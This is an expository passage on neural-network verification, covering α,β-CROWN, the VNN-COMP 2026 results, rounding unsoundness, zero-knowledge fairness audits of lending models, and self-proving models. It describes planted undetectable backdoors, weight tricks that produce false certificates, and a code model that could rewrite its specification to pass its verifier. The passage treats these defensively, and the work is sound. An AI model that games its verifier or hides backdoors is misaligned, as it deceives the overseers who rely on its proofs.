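*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with splitting. The verifier replaces each undecided ReLU with an upper and a lower line and derives a bound on the output in terms of the inputs. It then adjusts the slopes α to tighten the bound as much as possible. If the bound satisfies the specification, the proof is complete.

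Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem in two, with an undecided neuron active in one part and inactive in the other. It bounds each part, discards those that satisfy the specification, and splits the rest again. The search ends when no problems remain, when it finds a counterexample, or when time runs out. A graphics processor can bound many of these problems at once, which is much faster than solving them one by one. The next case, a cryptographic audit of a lending model, also uses CROWN's bounds.

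The β in the name is a multiplier that lets the bound take account of a split. In the small network, suppose the verifier assumes that neuron a is active, so that a = x, but still uses the upper line for b. The bound is then

y ≥ x − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = x/2,

which falls to −0.5 at x = −1, even though a cannot be active there. Since x is at least 0 whenever a is active, subtracting βx for some positive β can only lower the right-hand side, so the bound remains valid. With β = ½ it becomes 0 for every x. If the verifier splits on b as well, the same technique gives 0.5 in all four combinations, which completes the proof.

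In exact arithmetic, splitting the problem into enough cases would settle every verification question about a ReLU network. Researchers call such a method *complete*. The number of cases can double with each split, so a complete verifier may still run out of time.

### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered thirteen tools in VNN-COMP in July 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 questions about 467 networks. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout scored zero. The best tool on each benchmark scored 100, and the others scored in proportion.

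| Tool | Place | Score out of 2,400 | Proved | Refuted | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| Agate | 13 | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the questions and left 208 unanswered. Its team had proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, which might seem to give it an advantage, but those seven include the only three on which it did not score 100. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

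The ACAS Xu networks have become easy for solvers to check. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each answered all 186 questions about them within the limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 requirements and refuting 47. The 186 included the questions on which Reluplex had run out of time in 2017.

Size alone does not make a network hard to verify. The largest in the competition, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, is about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its robustness properties, though some allow only a single pixel to change. Much smaller image classifiers, trained to be certifiable, were harder. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 questions about them, which were selected to include difficult ones, and no other tool solved more.

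Before proposing that benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about the same classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, and 2,994 remained undecided. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, the better of two networks had a certified accuracy of 35.49% and classified 57.19% of unaltered images correctly. The leading adversarially trained network classifies 73.71% of images correctly under attack at that radius, but this accuracy is not certified.

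### Detecting a wrong answer

The organisers usually do not know the right answers in advance. When two tools give conflicting results, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A false proof is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample.

One benchmark consists of 200 questions about small vision transformers, a type of image classifier. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, and α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. The benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof, because its designers had removed images for which an attack found an adversarial example, and no tool reported a counterexample for any of the rest. ACT's 200 proofs may all be correct, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

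SobolBox, another entrant, reported that 204 properties hold. It bases such answers on sampling and optimisation, and its developer calls them "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still counted them alongside proofs. A developer who tells a forum that a tool "verified" a network should therefore have to explain how the tool reached that result.

Some benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. One uses 3-SAT problems with known answers, following the construction by Katz and colleagues. Another, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer on this benchmark. Ordinary bugs can also cause wrong answers, and Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid.

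Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require a proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds. If an independent program could check that proof, a forum would no longer need to trust the large, complicated verifier that produced it.

### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can affect both the verifier and the network it checks. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected its equations if the error exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee that the solver would never approve a false claim, a property called *soundness*.

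A verifier that calculates perfectly can still be wrong about the network in use, because rounding can make the network's output depend on the order of its arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. In standard double precision, this equals 0 when calculated from left to right, because 2^53 + 1 rounds down to 2^53, but 1 when the subtraction is done first. A deployed network may add its numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and can vary between runs.

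Szász and colleagues proved that a correct bound on a network computed in exact arithmetic need not hold for the deployed network. They then built networks whose harmful behaviour appears only with a particular numerical precision or order of operations, and every verifier they tested missed it. Giving the verifier more precise arithmetic would not help, because it would still be checking the exact network instead of the deployed one.

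Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much rounding matters in practice. The certifier's own calculations were exact and, like *LipNeXt*, it relied on a limit to how fast the network's scores can change. For three normally trained image networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search among ordinary digital images found none at the usual radii.

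Murray then altered a network for handwritten digits as a dishonest developer might, adding one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, these steps almost entirely cancel and the certificates stay the same. In single precision, neighbouring numbers just below a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding introduces much larger errors. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images, but for 24 of these Murray found another image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. After a similar change to a CIFAR-10 network, at least 7.9% of its certificates were false.

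For an honest developer, then, rounding may be a minor problem at the radii people care about, but it is more serious for a forum that distrusts the developer, because the developer supplies the weights. Murray calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the perturbation set and requires the winning class to lead by that much more. The new certifier takes milliseconds per input and rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. It approves fewer inputs, though the loss was small except on CIFAR-10. The method covers only simple, fully connected networks and assumes standard rounding. Murray used a proof assistant to check the theory, but not the Python program that issues the certificates.

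Developers may also round the weights to save memory. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that treats each weight as a range of possible values. The tool was tested on a digit classifier with rounding errors in one layer, equivalent to storing that layer's weights in 8 bits. It proved for 69 of 100 images that these errors would not change the classification, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The tool does not yet model the low-precision arithmetic that such a network may use when it runs.

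Rounding also makes it harder to decide what counts as a counterexample. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance in the specification, so the rules could accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers recompute the output in a fixed software environment. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but its counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof, so contradictory answers can still both earn points. This makes the verdicts reproducible, but the same network might behave differently on other hardware.

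### Training the same network again

A proof covers one trained network, and retraining the same design can produce a network with very different guarantees. Le and Cao, whose digit classifiers varied widely with the random seed, also trained ten networks to detect frost in NASA images of Mars. The share of images certified varied less across the frost networks, with standard deviations of 4.9 to 11.8 percentage points at different radii. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had only five minutes per image, so some of the spread in both experiments may reflect how hard each network is to verify rather than how robust it is.

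One reply is that a developer can train several networks and use the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao object that this tunes the random seed to the test images, and that the chosen network may do worse on new ones. They split their 100 images in half and compared the networks' results on the two halves. The correlation between halves was at least 0.966 for the digits but as low as 0.311 for the Mars images. With only ten networks, a correlation of 0.311 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the Mars result is weak evidence either way. In any case, a developer can choose the network using one set of images and report its certified share on another.

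A proof about the network in use remains valid even if results vary between seeds. The variation matters if a developer relies on published figures for a training method, or retrains a network and keeps quoting the old proofs. For example, a developer who retrained the ACAS Xu network that broke its "weak left" requirement would have to repeat every earlier proof about that network.

### Inputs that nobody checked

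*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* objects to how researchers choose inputs for robustness tests. Since only a constant classifier is robust at every input, tests at chosen points can miss the inputs where robustness fails. In the paper's one-feature example, the classifier's output changes at about 0.6946. Checks at the five training points (0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1) would find the classifier robust at any radius below 0.0054 and miss this boundary. The paper concludes that findings of robustness in VNN-COMP, which draws its test inputs from existing datasets, are "necessarily incorrect".

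This objection is too broad. A proof about one photograph is correct for that photograph, even if the classifier fails on others. The objection does apply to a developer who calls a classifier "certified robust" after checking a hundred images.

The developer might reply that the images are a fair sample of those the classifier will receive. According to the paper, however, developers infer the distribution of future inputs from a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and unlikely inputs can still occur. Both points are fair, but they apply equally to average accuracy. The certified share of a sample is still a useful estimate for similar cases, as long as nobody presents it as a guarantee for every input.

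The paper suggests using the same solvers to explain decisions. For a refused loan application, the procedure starts with every feature fixed at its actual value. It frees one feature, and the solver checks whether any permitted change to that feature could reverse the refusal. If so, the feature is fixed again; if not, it stays free. The procedure then repeats this for each remaining feature, letting all the free ones vary together. The features still fixed at the end are enough to guarantee the refusal, within the permitted distance. If they are income and existing debt, the applicant knows which facts to dispute, and a forum can ask the lender whether those facts justify a refusal.

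Requirements like those for ACAS Xu largely avoid the problem of checking only around chosen points, because they cover whole regions and allow the output to change outside them. Some requirements now cover every state of a system within stated limits. In one benchmark in the 2026 competition, tools must determine whether safety conditions for a controlled system hold throughout its state space, which has two to six dimensions. Three tools settled all 12 cases, showing that the conditions held in six and failed in six.

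## A private lending model audited by cryptographic proof

A solver can check a network only if it has the weights, and many companies keep theirs secret. A lender may regard its model as a trade secret, and the weights can also leak information about the customers whose records were used in training. A woman refused a loan still has good reason to ask whether the model treats like cases alike, for instance whether it would have approved a man with the same income and debts. The lender can answer that question with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a claim is true without revealing the model or anything else.

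### Individual fairness as robustness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), turned the idea of treating like cases alike into a mathematical condition called individual fairness. It requires a distance d(x, x') that measures how much two applicants differ in ways relevant to the loan. Let M(x) be the probability that the lender approves applicant x. The lender is individually fair if

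|M(x) − M(x')| ≤ d(x, x') for every pair of applicants x and x'.

This is a Lipschitz condition, like the limit that *LipNeXt* places on how fast a network's scores can change. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points.

If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same application, M(x) is either 0 or 1, and the condition requires the same decision for any two applicants less than 1 apart. As with robustness at every input, only a constant classifier can satisfy this if small steps connect all possible applicants. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by allowing random decisions, so the chance of approval can rise gradually with income.

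Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, keep the fixed classifier f and instead ask whether the condition holds around one applicant x*:

f(x) = f(x*) for all x with d(x, x*) ≤ ε.

This is local robustness under a distance that ignores the protected attribute, such as gender, and is Euclidean on the other features. The perturbation set therefore contains everyone whose other features lie within ε of the applicant's, whatever their gender. At ε = 0, the question is whether changing the gender alone would change the decision.

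Khedr and Shoukry's *CertiFair* either verifies that a network treats every pair of similar people alike or finds a pair that it treats differently. A useful model can pass this test if "similar" means identical apart from the protected attribute. But if "similar" also covers people with slightly different incomes, again only a constant classifier can pass.

Yadav and colleagues suggest that an expert in the field choose the distance measure. That choice matters because a postcode that indicates ethnicity counts as an ordinary feature unless somebody excludes it. A lender could therefore refuse a whole neighbourhood and still obtain large fairness radii. A large radius also makes recourse harder for a refused applicant, as local robustness always does.

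### Proving a fairness radius with FairProof

In FairProof, the lender publishes a *commitment* to its model's weights before putting the model into use. The commitment is a short string computed from the weights and some random numbers. It reveals nothing about the weights, but the lender cannot later find different weights that match it. The type of network is public.

When an applicant submits x*, the lender returns its decision, a radius ε and a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produce both. A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into regions, and it is linear within each region because every neuron there stays either active or inactive. To find ε, FairProof uses an algorithm called GeoCert, which starts in the region that contains x* and repeatedly checks the nearest wall it has not yet examined. If the decision changes at that wall, the search stops. Otherwise, GeoCert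 adds the walls of the region behind it to the list of walls to check. FairProof runs this search once for each value of the protected attribute, holding the attribute fixed, and reports the smallest distance as ε.

Calculating the exact distance to a wall means solving an optimisation problem, which would take a lot of computation to prove. FairProof instead uses the distance to the flat surface on which the wall lies, given by |b − a·x*| / ‖a‖ for the surface a·x = b. Because the wall is part of that surface, it cannot be closer than the surface is, so this shortcut can make the radius too small but not too large.

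The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but the proof covers only those the search visited. The lender proves that the first region contains x*, that the distances are correct, that each new region shares a wall with the previous one, that the search always took the nearest wall, and that the decision changes at the final wall. The applicant learns the decision, the radius, and how many walls the search examined, but nothing else about the weights.

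The published algorithms, however, prove the decision for the applicant without comparing it with the decision for other values of the protected attribute, so the proof doesn't rule out the discrimination that the applicant asked about. Suppose a model approves men whose income, scaled from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.3, and women whose income exceeds 0.7. It refuses a woman with an income of 0.5 but would approve a man with the same income, so it is not fair to her at any radius, even zero. FairProof would still report a fairness radius of 0.2, because with gender fixed at either value, the decision changes at a distance of 0.2. The lender could easily fix this by using the system's existing step for proving a single decision once for each value of the protected attribute.

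Yadav and colleagues tested FairProof on two credit datasets and one income dataset, with gender or foreign-worker status as the protected attribute. Their networks had two hidden layers with six to ten neurons in total. Proving the result for one applicant took 1.2 to 4.9 minutes on average, after up to 3.6 minutes of work that the lender could do in advance. Checking a proof took seconds. The researchers acknowledge that the method may not be practical for very large models, since the search could visit a huge number of walls.

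### Larger networks with PANDA

Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, extend such proofs to much larger networks. Their system, PANDA, relies on CROWN, the method from the aircraft case that encloses each neuron's output between two lines. Finding good lines takes a search, but checking them takes only a few comparisons, so PANDA leaves the search out of the proof. It works in four steps:

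1. The lender commits to the weights. The applicant's data, the radius ε and the claim to be proved are public.
2. The lender runs CROWN privately, with all numbers rounded to integers of limited size, and keeps every intermediate result.
3. The lender commits to those results as well.
4. The lender proves in zero knowledge that the committed numbers fit together. Each matrix product must be correct, each pair of lines must enclose its neuron's output, and the final bound must satisfy the claim.

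The lines are the difficult part because they have to hold for infinitely many values. In the small network used earlier to explain CROWN, x ranges from −1 to 1 and the upper line for ReLU(x) is (x + 1)/2. The lender only has to prove that this line meets ReLU at both ends, where it equals 0 and 1. ReLU never curves downwards, so a line that meets it at both ends cannot fall below it in between. The lender also proves that the lower line passes through zero with a slope of 0 or 1. PANDA can also accommodate a slope of ½, which gave a tighter bound in the earlier example, but the lender must then prove that the slope lies between 0 and 1.

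Some networks use smooth S-shaped functions such as tanh instead of ReLU. The gap between a line and such a curve is smallest either at an end of the range or at one of at most two points where their slopes match, so four comparisons are enough. Revealing which of the equal-slope points fall inside the range would leak information about the weights, so Zhong and colleagues devised a set of inequalities that the lender can prove in the same way wherever those points fall.

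PANDA takes about 5 minutes to prove a robustness claim about a network with 2.9 million weights, and the proof takes about 10 seconds to check. Proving took an average of 226 seconds for a ReLU network of this size and 334 seconds for a tanh network. Running CROWN without cryptography took less than half a second, so secrecy requires the lender to use roughly 500 times as much computing time or more.

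Zhong and colleagues also compared the two systems on one input to a FairProof network with ten hidden neurons:

| | FairProof | PANDA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove | 66.0 seconds | 34.9 seconds |
| Time to check | 0.02 seconds | 1.21 seconds |
| Size of proof | 19 kilobytes | 4 megabytes |

PANDA's advantage over FairProof grows quickly with network size. On a digit classifier with 20 neurons per hidden layer, PANDA took 23 seconds per image. FairProof failed on all five images tried, running for more than an hour on four and exhausting 512 gigabytes of memory on the other.

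PANDA allows every feature to vary by the same ε. To prove fairness, the lender would instead have to let the protected attribute take all its values while the other features varied only slightly. This would change only the range of inputs in the calculation. A single bound would then cover men and women together, which would also avoid the gap in FairProof's algorithms.

The reported times come from code that omits the zero-knowledge part of the cryptography. Zhong and colleagues expect adding it to increase proving time by only a small factor, but they warn against using the current code to protect a confidential model.

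Rounding is a bigger concern for a forum that distrusts the lender. PANDA checks calculations with rounded numbers, and Zhong and colleagues have not proved that a network that passes these checks is robust. In their tests, PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN had certified, but they tried no other claims, so the tests don't show whether it rejects false ones. A dishonest lender might choose weights that magnify rounding errors, as Murray did to obtain false certificates in ordinary computer arithmetic. Azkaban, another zero-knowledge system from 2026, provably accounts for rounding, but it is slower and its proofs are much larger.

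PANDA also inherits CROWN's loose bounds. CROWN certified 54 of 100 inputs in one test on medical questions, and only 3 of 100 in another on distinguishing human-written from machine-written text. An applicant who receives no proof cannot tell whether the decision is unstable or the bounds are too loose to show that it is stable.

### When both sides keep their data secret

In FairProof and PANDA, the lender sees the input it makes a claim about. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, SecureCROWN, that hides the input from the model's owner. The two sides calculate CROWN's bound together without either seeing the other's data.

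Each side splits each of its secret numbers into two shares that look random separately but add up to the secret, and gives one share to the other side. To add two secret numbers, each side adds its own shares. Multiplication requires matching random numbers, which a trusted dealer hands out in advance. At the end, the model's owner sends its share of the final bound to the data owner, who adds the two shares and learns the bound but nothing else about the weights. A positive bound certifies robustness, but a negative one is inconclusive. The calculation takes 0.1 to 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection.

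The security proof assumes that both sides follow the protocol, even if they try to learn more than they should from the messages they receive. This is reasonable for a hospital and a software supplier that trust each other but cannot legally share patient records or weights. In a dispute, however, a lender that wanted to hide discrimination could enter the weights of a fairer model, and the protocol would not detect it. As Zhong and colleagues point out, nobody else can verify the result, so an applicant could not use it as proof in court. By contrast, anyone can check PANDA's proof, and its guarantee is meant to hold even if the lender cheats.

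### What a commitment adds

A proof that a secret network is fair does little for an applicant unless that network made the decision. A lender could pass an audit with one model and then use another, or use different models for different customers. A cryptographic commitment prevents this if the lender publishes one string that binds it to a single model and has to prove that every decision came from that model.

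South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, apply this idea to published test results. The developer publishes the results with a hash, or fingerprint, of the model's weights and a proof that a model with that hash produced them. Users can later demand a proof that a particular answer came from a model with the same hash. Proving takes much longer than answering, but the developer can answer at once and supply the proof later, or only when somebody challenges the answer.

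Even occasional challenges can be effective. Suppose a lender secretly uses another model that changes 5% of its decisions. The lender could not prove a changed decision, because the committed model gives a different answer. If an auditor challenges 60 decisions chosen at random, the chance of missing all the changed ones is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. A secret model that made the same decisions would go unnoticed, but the outcomes for those applicants would be the same.

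A commitment also preserves evidence. A court could order the lender to disclose the weights in confidence, then recalculate the string to confirm that the lender was using those weights at the time. The lender could not blame an earlier version of the model or quietly correct the fault before the hearing. This works only if everyone sees the same string and the lender issues a new one each time it retrains the model. The applicant also has to know what data the lender entered. If the lender adds a credit score that the applicant cannot see, the proof may be valid but use another person's score.

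### Testing a committed model on independent data

An auditor may want to know how a model treats applicants in general. The usual method is to test the model on a sample and have the lender prove the result in zero knowledge. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can pass such an audit on data its provider already knows and still perform badly on fresh data from the same source. The cryptographic proof is correct about the test data, but the auditor wants to know about people who are not in that data.

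Luck and colleagues therefore define security in terms of the distribution D from which applicants come. A provider should pass with high probability if its model has the required property on D, and should fail with high probability if its model falls clearly short, even if it departs from the protocol. A model that falls only slightly short can still pass, because a finite sample may not reflect D exactly. The provider must also be unable to change the model after committing to it, and the auditor should learn nothing about the model except that it has the property.

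Their remedy is to fix the order of events. The provider commits to the model, the auditor then draws test cases at random from D, and only after that does the provider prove the result on those cases. If the model is fixed before the draw, its errors on n cases are independent, and the observed error rate differs from the true rate by more than δ with probability at most

2 exp(−2nδ²).

Suppose a lender promises an error rate of at most 6%. The auditor draws 10,000 cases, sets δ at 0.02 and passes the model if its observed error rate is at most 8%. The formula gives 2 exp(−8), or about 0.07%. A model with a true error rate of 6% or less has at most this chance of failing, and a model with a true rate above 10% has at most this chance of passing. A model with a true rate between 6% and 10% may pass or fail. Halving δ to 0.01 while keeping the same bound requires 40,000 cases. These bounds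 don't hold if the lender sees the cases before committing to a model, because it can then choose a model to suit them.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published auditing schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable. Several descriptions do not state whether the provider must commit before seeing the test data, and many propose using public datasets, which any provider can obtain in advance. Independent data is also hard to maintain, because an audit usually reveals the test cases to the provider. The auditor then needs new ones for the next audit, unless further cryptography keeps them hidden or the audit uses real customers' requests. Even a properly drawn sample can go out of date. Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, note that fairness certified on a fixed dataset can fail when the distribution changes.

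Accuracy is especially hard to audit in lending, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Individual fairness can be audited without knowing who would have repaid, because it compares the model's decisions with each other.

Certificates for individual inputs largely avoid the problem of known test data. Each certificate covers the applicant's own data and every point in the perturbation set, so nobody has to generalise from a sample. Luck and colleagues therefore list FairProof among the schemes that withstand the problem, but they note that such certificates guarantee nothing about people who have not yet applied. Zhong and colleagues warn that a company could present its certificates selectively. If a lender publishes only its successful proofs, the public cannot tell how many applicants it failed to produce one for.

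An auditor could combine the two approaches by drawing 10,000 fresh applications after the lender commits and asking for a fairness proof on each. If the auditor counts every missing proof as an error, the same formula limits the share of future applicants without one, as long as they come from the same distribution. PANDA takes 34.9 seconds per proof on the small FairProof network, so 10,000 proofs would take about four days on a single processor core. For the ReLU network with 2.9 million weights, they would take 26 days, though many machines could share the work.

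### Models from an untrusted trainer

A lender may have bought the model from another company and have reason to distrust it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, show that a model from an untrusted trainer can pass every efficient test of robustness without being robust. A test is efficient if its running time stays manageable as the model grows. The result relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and on the training method having a particular weakness. For the case where examiners can see all the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that two simple training methods have this weakness and leave open how many others do.

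For training methods that do, the result also limits what certificates can achieve. Suppose an efficient certifier never approves a false claim. The untrusted trainer's model has an adversarial example near every input, so the certifier must reject it at any radius that includes those examples. If the certifier regularly approved honestly trained models at the same radius, its answers would distinguish them from the untrusted trainer's model, which the theorem rules out. So it must also reject nearly all honestly trained models, even those that are perfectly robust.

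Conversely, if an efficient and sound certifier often succeeds on honest models from some training method, that method cannot have the weakness at the certified radius. In PANDA's evaluation, CROWN certified between 93 and 100 of 100 test images for each digit classifier, which suggests that their training methods lack this weakness, at least at the small radii tested.

The distinction between tests and certificates matters most when a forum distrusts the trainer. A valid certificate holds for the weights as they are, whoever chose them, but a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness if the trainer may have prepared for it. A missing certificate does not show bad faith, because an honestly trained model may not get one either.

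Goldwasser and colleagues consider three ways to reduce the risk without having to detect a bad model. One is to add random noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing. This helps only if the buyer knows how large the harmful changes might be, since a trainer who knows the noise level can rely on larger ones. Another is for the buyer to train the model a little further, but they show that a dishonest trainer can build a model whose weakness survives this. The third is for the trainer to prove that it followed an agreed training procedure, using random numbers it did not choose. This could protect a bank that rents computing power to run its own procedure. It is much harder to apply when the bank is paying for expertise and lets the trainer choose the procedure.

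## A model that proves each answer it gives

The lender's cryptographic proofs show how a secret model behaves on inputs near an applicant's data, but they don't show that its decision was right. For some tasks, a program can check whether the answer is correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train *self-proving models*, which give a proof with each answer. Anyone who receives an answer needs to trust only the program that checks the proof, not the model or its developer.

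### A guarantee for every input and an average

Suppose every input x has one correct output F(x). A *verifier* V is a program that receives x and a proposed output y, exchanges messages with a *prover*, and then accepts or rejects y. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** there is an honest prover with which V always accepts the correct output F(x), for every x.
- **Soundness:** for every x and every wrong y, V accepts with probability at most s, whatever the prover does.

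The number s is the *soundness error*. The prover may know V's code and have unlimited computing power. V must also use less computation than the honest prover, since otherwise it could work out the answer itself.

People design the verifier by hand and can prove once that it meets both conditions. Training gives no such assurance about a model, which will fail to prove some of its answers. Amit and colleagues therefore define a model's *verifiability* as an average:

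β = Pr[V accepts y], for x drawn at random from a distribution μ and y the model's output.

Whenever V accepts, either y is correct or V has accepted a wrong answer. The probability of a correct y is the model's average accuracy, and the probability that y is wrong and V still accepts it is at most s. So β is at most the average accuracy plus s, which means that

average accuracy ≥ β − s.

If a model has a verifiability of 96% and its verifier has a soundness error of 1%, the model must be right at least 95% of the time.

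The soundness error is the chance that V accepts a given wrong answer, which differs from the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. If a model were always wrong and the soundness error were 1%, V might accept one answer in a hundred, and every accepted answer would be wrong. Running the check three times with fresh random choices and requiring V to accept each time reduces a 1% soundness error to one in a million.

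### The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53, and the proof consists of the integers 1 and −1. The verifier makes two checks:

- 53 divides both numbers: 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.
- The two integers combine the numbers into 53: 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53.

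Since 53 divides both 212 and 159, it is a common divisor. The equation shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, and no number larger than 53 can do that. The same argument works for any two numbers and any integer coefficients that combine them into the proposed answer. Bézout's identity guarantees that such coefficients exist whenever the answer is correct.

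The verifier rejects 51 because dividing 212 by 51 leaves a remainder of 8. The number 1 divides both 212 and 159, but every integer combination of them is a multiple of 53, so no proof can make the verifier accept 1. The soundness error is therefore zero.

Paradise (2026), one of the method's inventors, gives the example of 92 and 78 in the lecture *Self-Proving Models*. Their greatest common divisor is 2, and the proof is the pair of integers −11 and 13, because −11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2. Checking the proof takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions. Finding the integers is usually harder than in this example.

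The experiment tests whether a neural network can learn to prove its answers. The task itself does not require a network, because Euclid's algorithm already solves it. In theory, the approach extends much further, because a verifier of this type exists for every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory. However, the honest prover may need an impractical amount of computing.

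### Training a network to prove its answers

Amit and colleagues trained small language models (6.3 million weights) on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In *transcript learning*, the network imitates examples that contain a correct answer and a proof the verifier accepts. An annotated version adds the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to each example. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the network generates its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. This second method requires no example proofs, but the network must already succeed some of the time.

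| Training method | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to give proofs lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, but a user of the last network can tell which answers are certainly right. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier would accept about 960, all of them correct, and reject about 40, of which 26 would be correct.

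After plain transcript learning, the verifier would reject 397 answers in 1,000, and 385 of those would be correct, so a rejection is only weak evidence of an error. A user who gets a rejection can ask again or find the answer another way.

Training with verifier feedback took more than a month on one graphics processor, compared with about 75 minutes for an annotated run. It improved the network more than the table shows, because the run started from a weaker network than the one in the second row. The paper gives the starting network's verifiability as 40% in one place and 48% in another.

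Verifiability depends on the distribution of inputs, just as average accuracy does. The 4% of answers without a proof could mostly come from one type of input, so some users would rarely receive a proof. Those users would at least see that the proof was missing, whereas a patient who gets a wrong diagnosis from a 94% accurate classifier has no warning.

Each task currently needs its own verifier and trained model. Developers of large language models have adopted a similar training method, usually called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which Amit and colleagues regard as an implementation of their own. But Paradise notes that the verifiers used so far have rarely been provably sound. For example, a program that compares answers with a stored key is adequate for training but cannot check the answer to a new question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points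 out that most research on checking model outputs either uses the checks only for training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes.

Even a sound verifier proves only that an answer meets the specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes language models trained to write programs with proofs. If a model could edit the specification, it could replace a hard problem with an easy one and prove its solution to that correct. The researchers therefore keep the specification fixed and audit each submitted program, rejecting any that fails the audit even if the verifier accepted it.

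### Correct answers and stable answers

Local robustness would be a mistake in the divisor task. The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, but it is 4 for 212 and 160, and 2 for 212 and 158. A network that gave the same answer for all three pairs would be wrong on at least two of them. Robustness is desirable only for changes that leave the right answer the same, such as swapping the two numbers.

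A fragile network can still prove some of its answers. It might prove that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, then give nonsense when the numbers are swapped. The first proof remains valid, and the verifier rejects the second answer. Fragility reduces how many answers a self-proving model can prove, but it does not make a sound verifier more likely to accept a wrong one. By contrast, a robust answer can be wrong, as many of the certified ImageNet labels were.

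Proofs and robustness also protect against different kinds of tampering. Suppose an attacker changes 159 to 160 before the numbers reach the network, which then returns 4 and a valid proof for the altered pair. A verifier that has the original numbers rejects this answer, because 4 does not divide 159. It would detect a wrong answer however large the change was, whereas a robustness certificate covers only changes within its radius. But if the verifier also receives the altered numbers, it will accept 4, which is correct only for the altered pair. A certificate is more useful when nobody still has the original input, as may happen with an edited photograph.

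Verifying a model's output requires a definition of correctness that a program can apply, and nobody has one for identifying melanoma in a photograph. A program that could reliably confirm the diagnosis from the photograph could also make the diagnosis, so an independent check requires a physical test such as a biopsy.

Even a physical test would not help with some tasks. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) considers tasks where the acceptable outputs depend on who is judging. Two moderators might disagree about whether a comment is offensive, and nothing in the comment determines which of them is right, so a verifier that sees only the comment and the label cannot settle the disagreement. Amit and colleagues extend their definition to tasks with many correct outputs or none, so having several acceptable answers is not an obstacle in itself.

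For tasks like these, researchers often test robustness instead, since that requires no definition of correctness.

### Checking whether a classifier is close to the best

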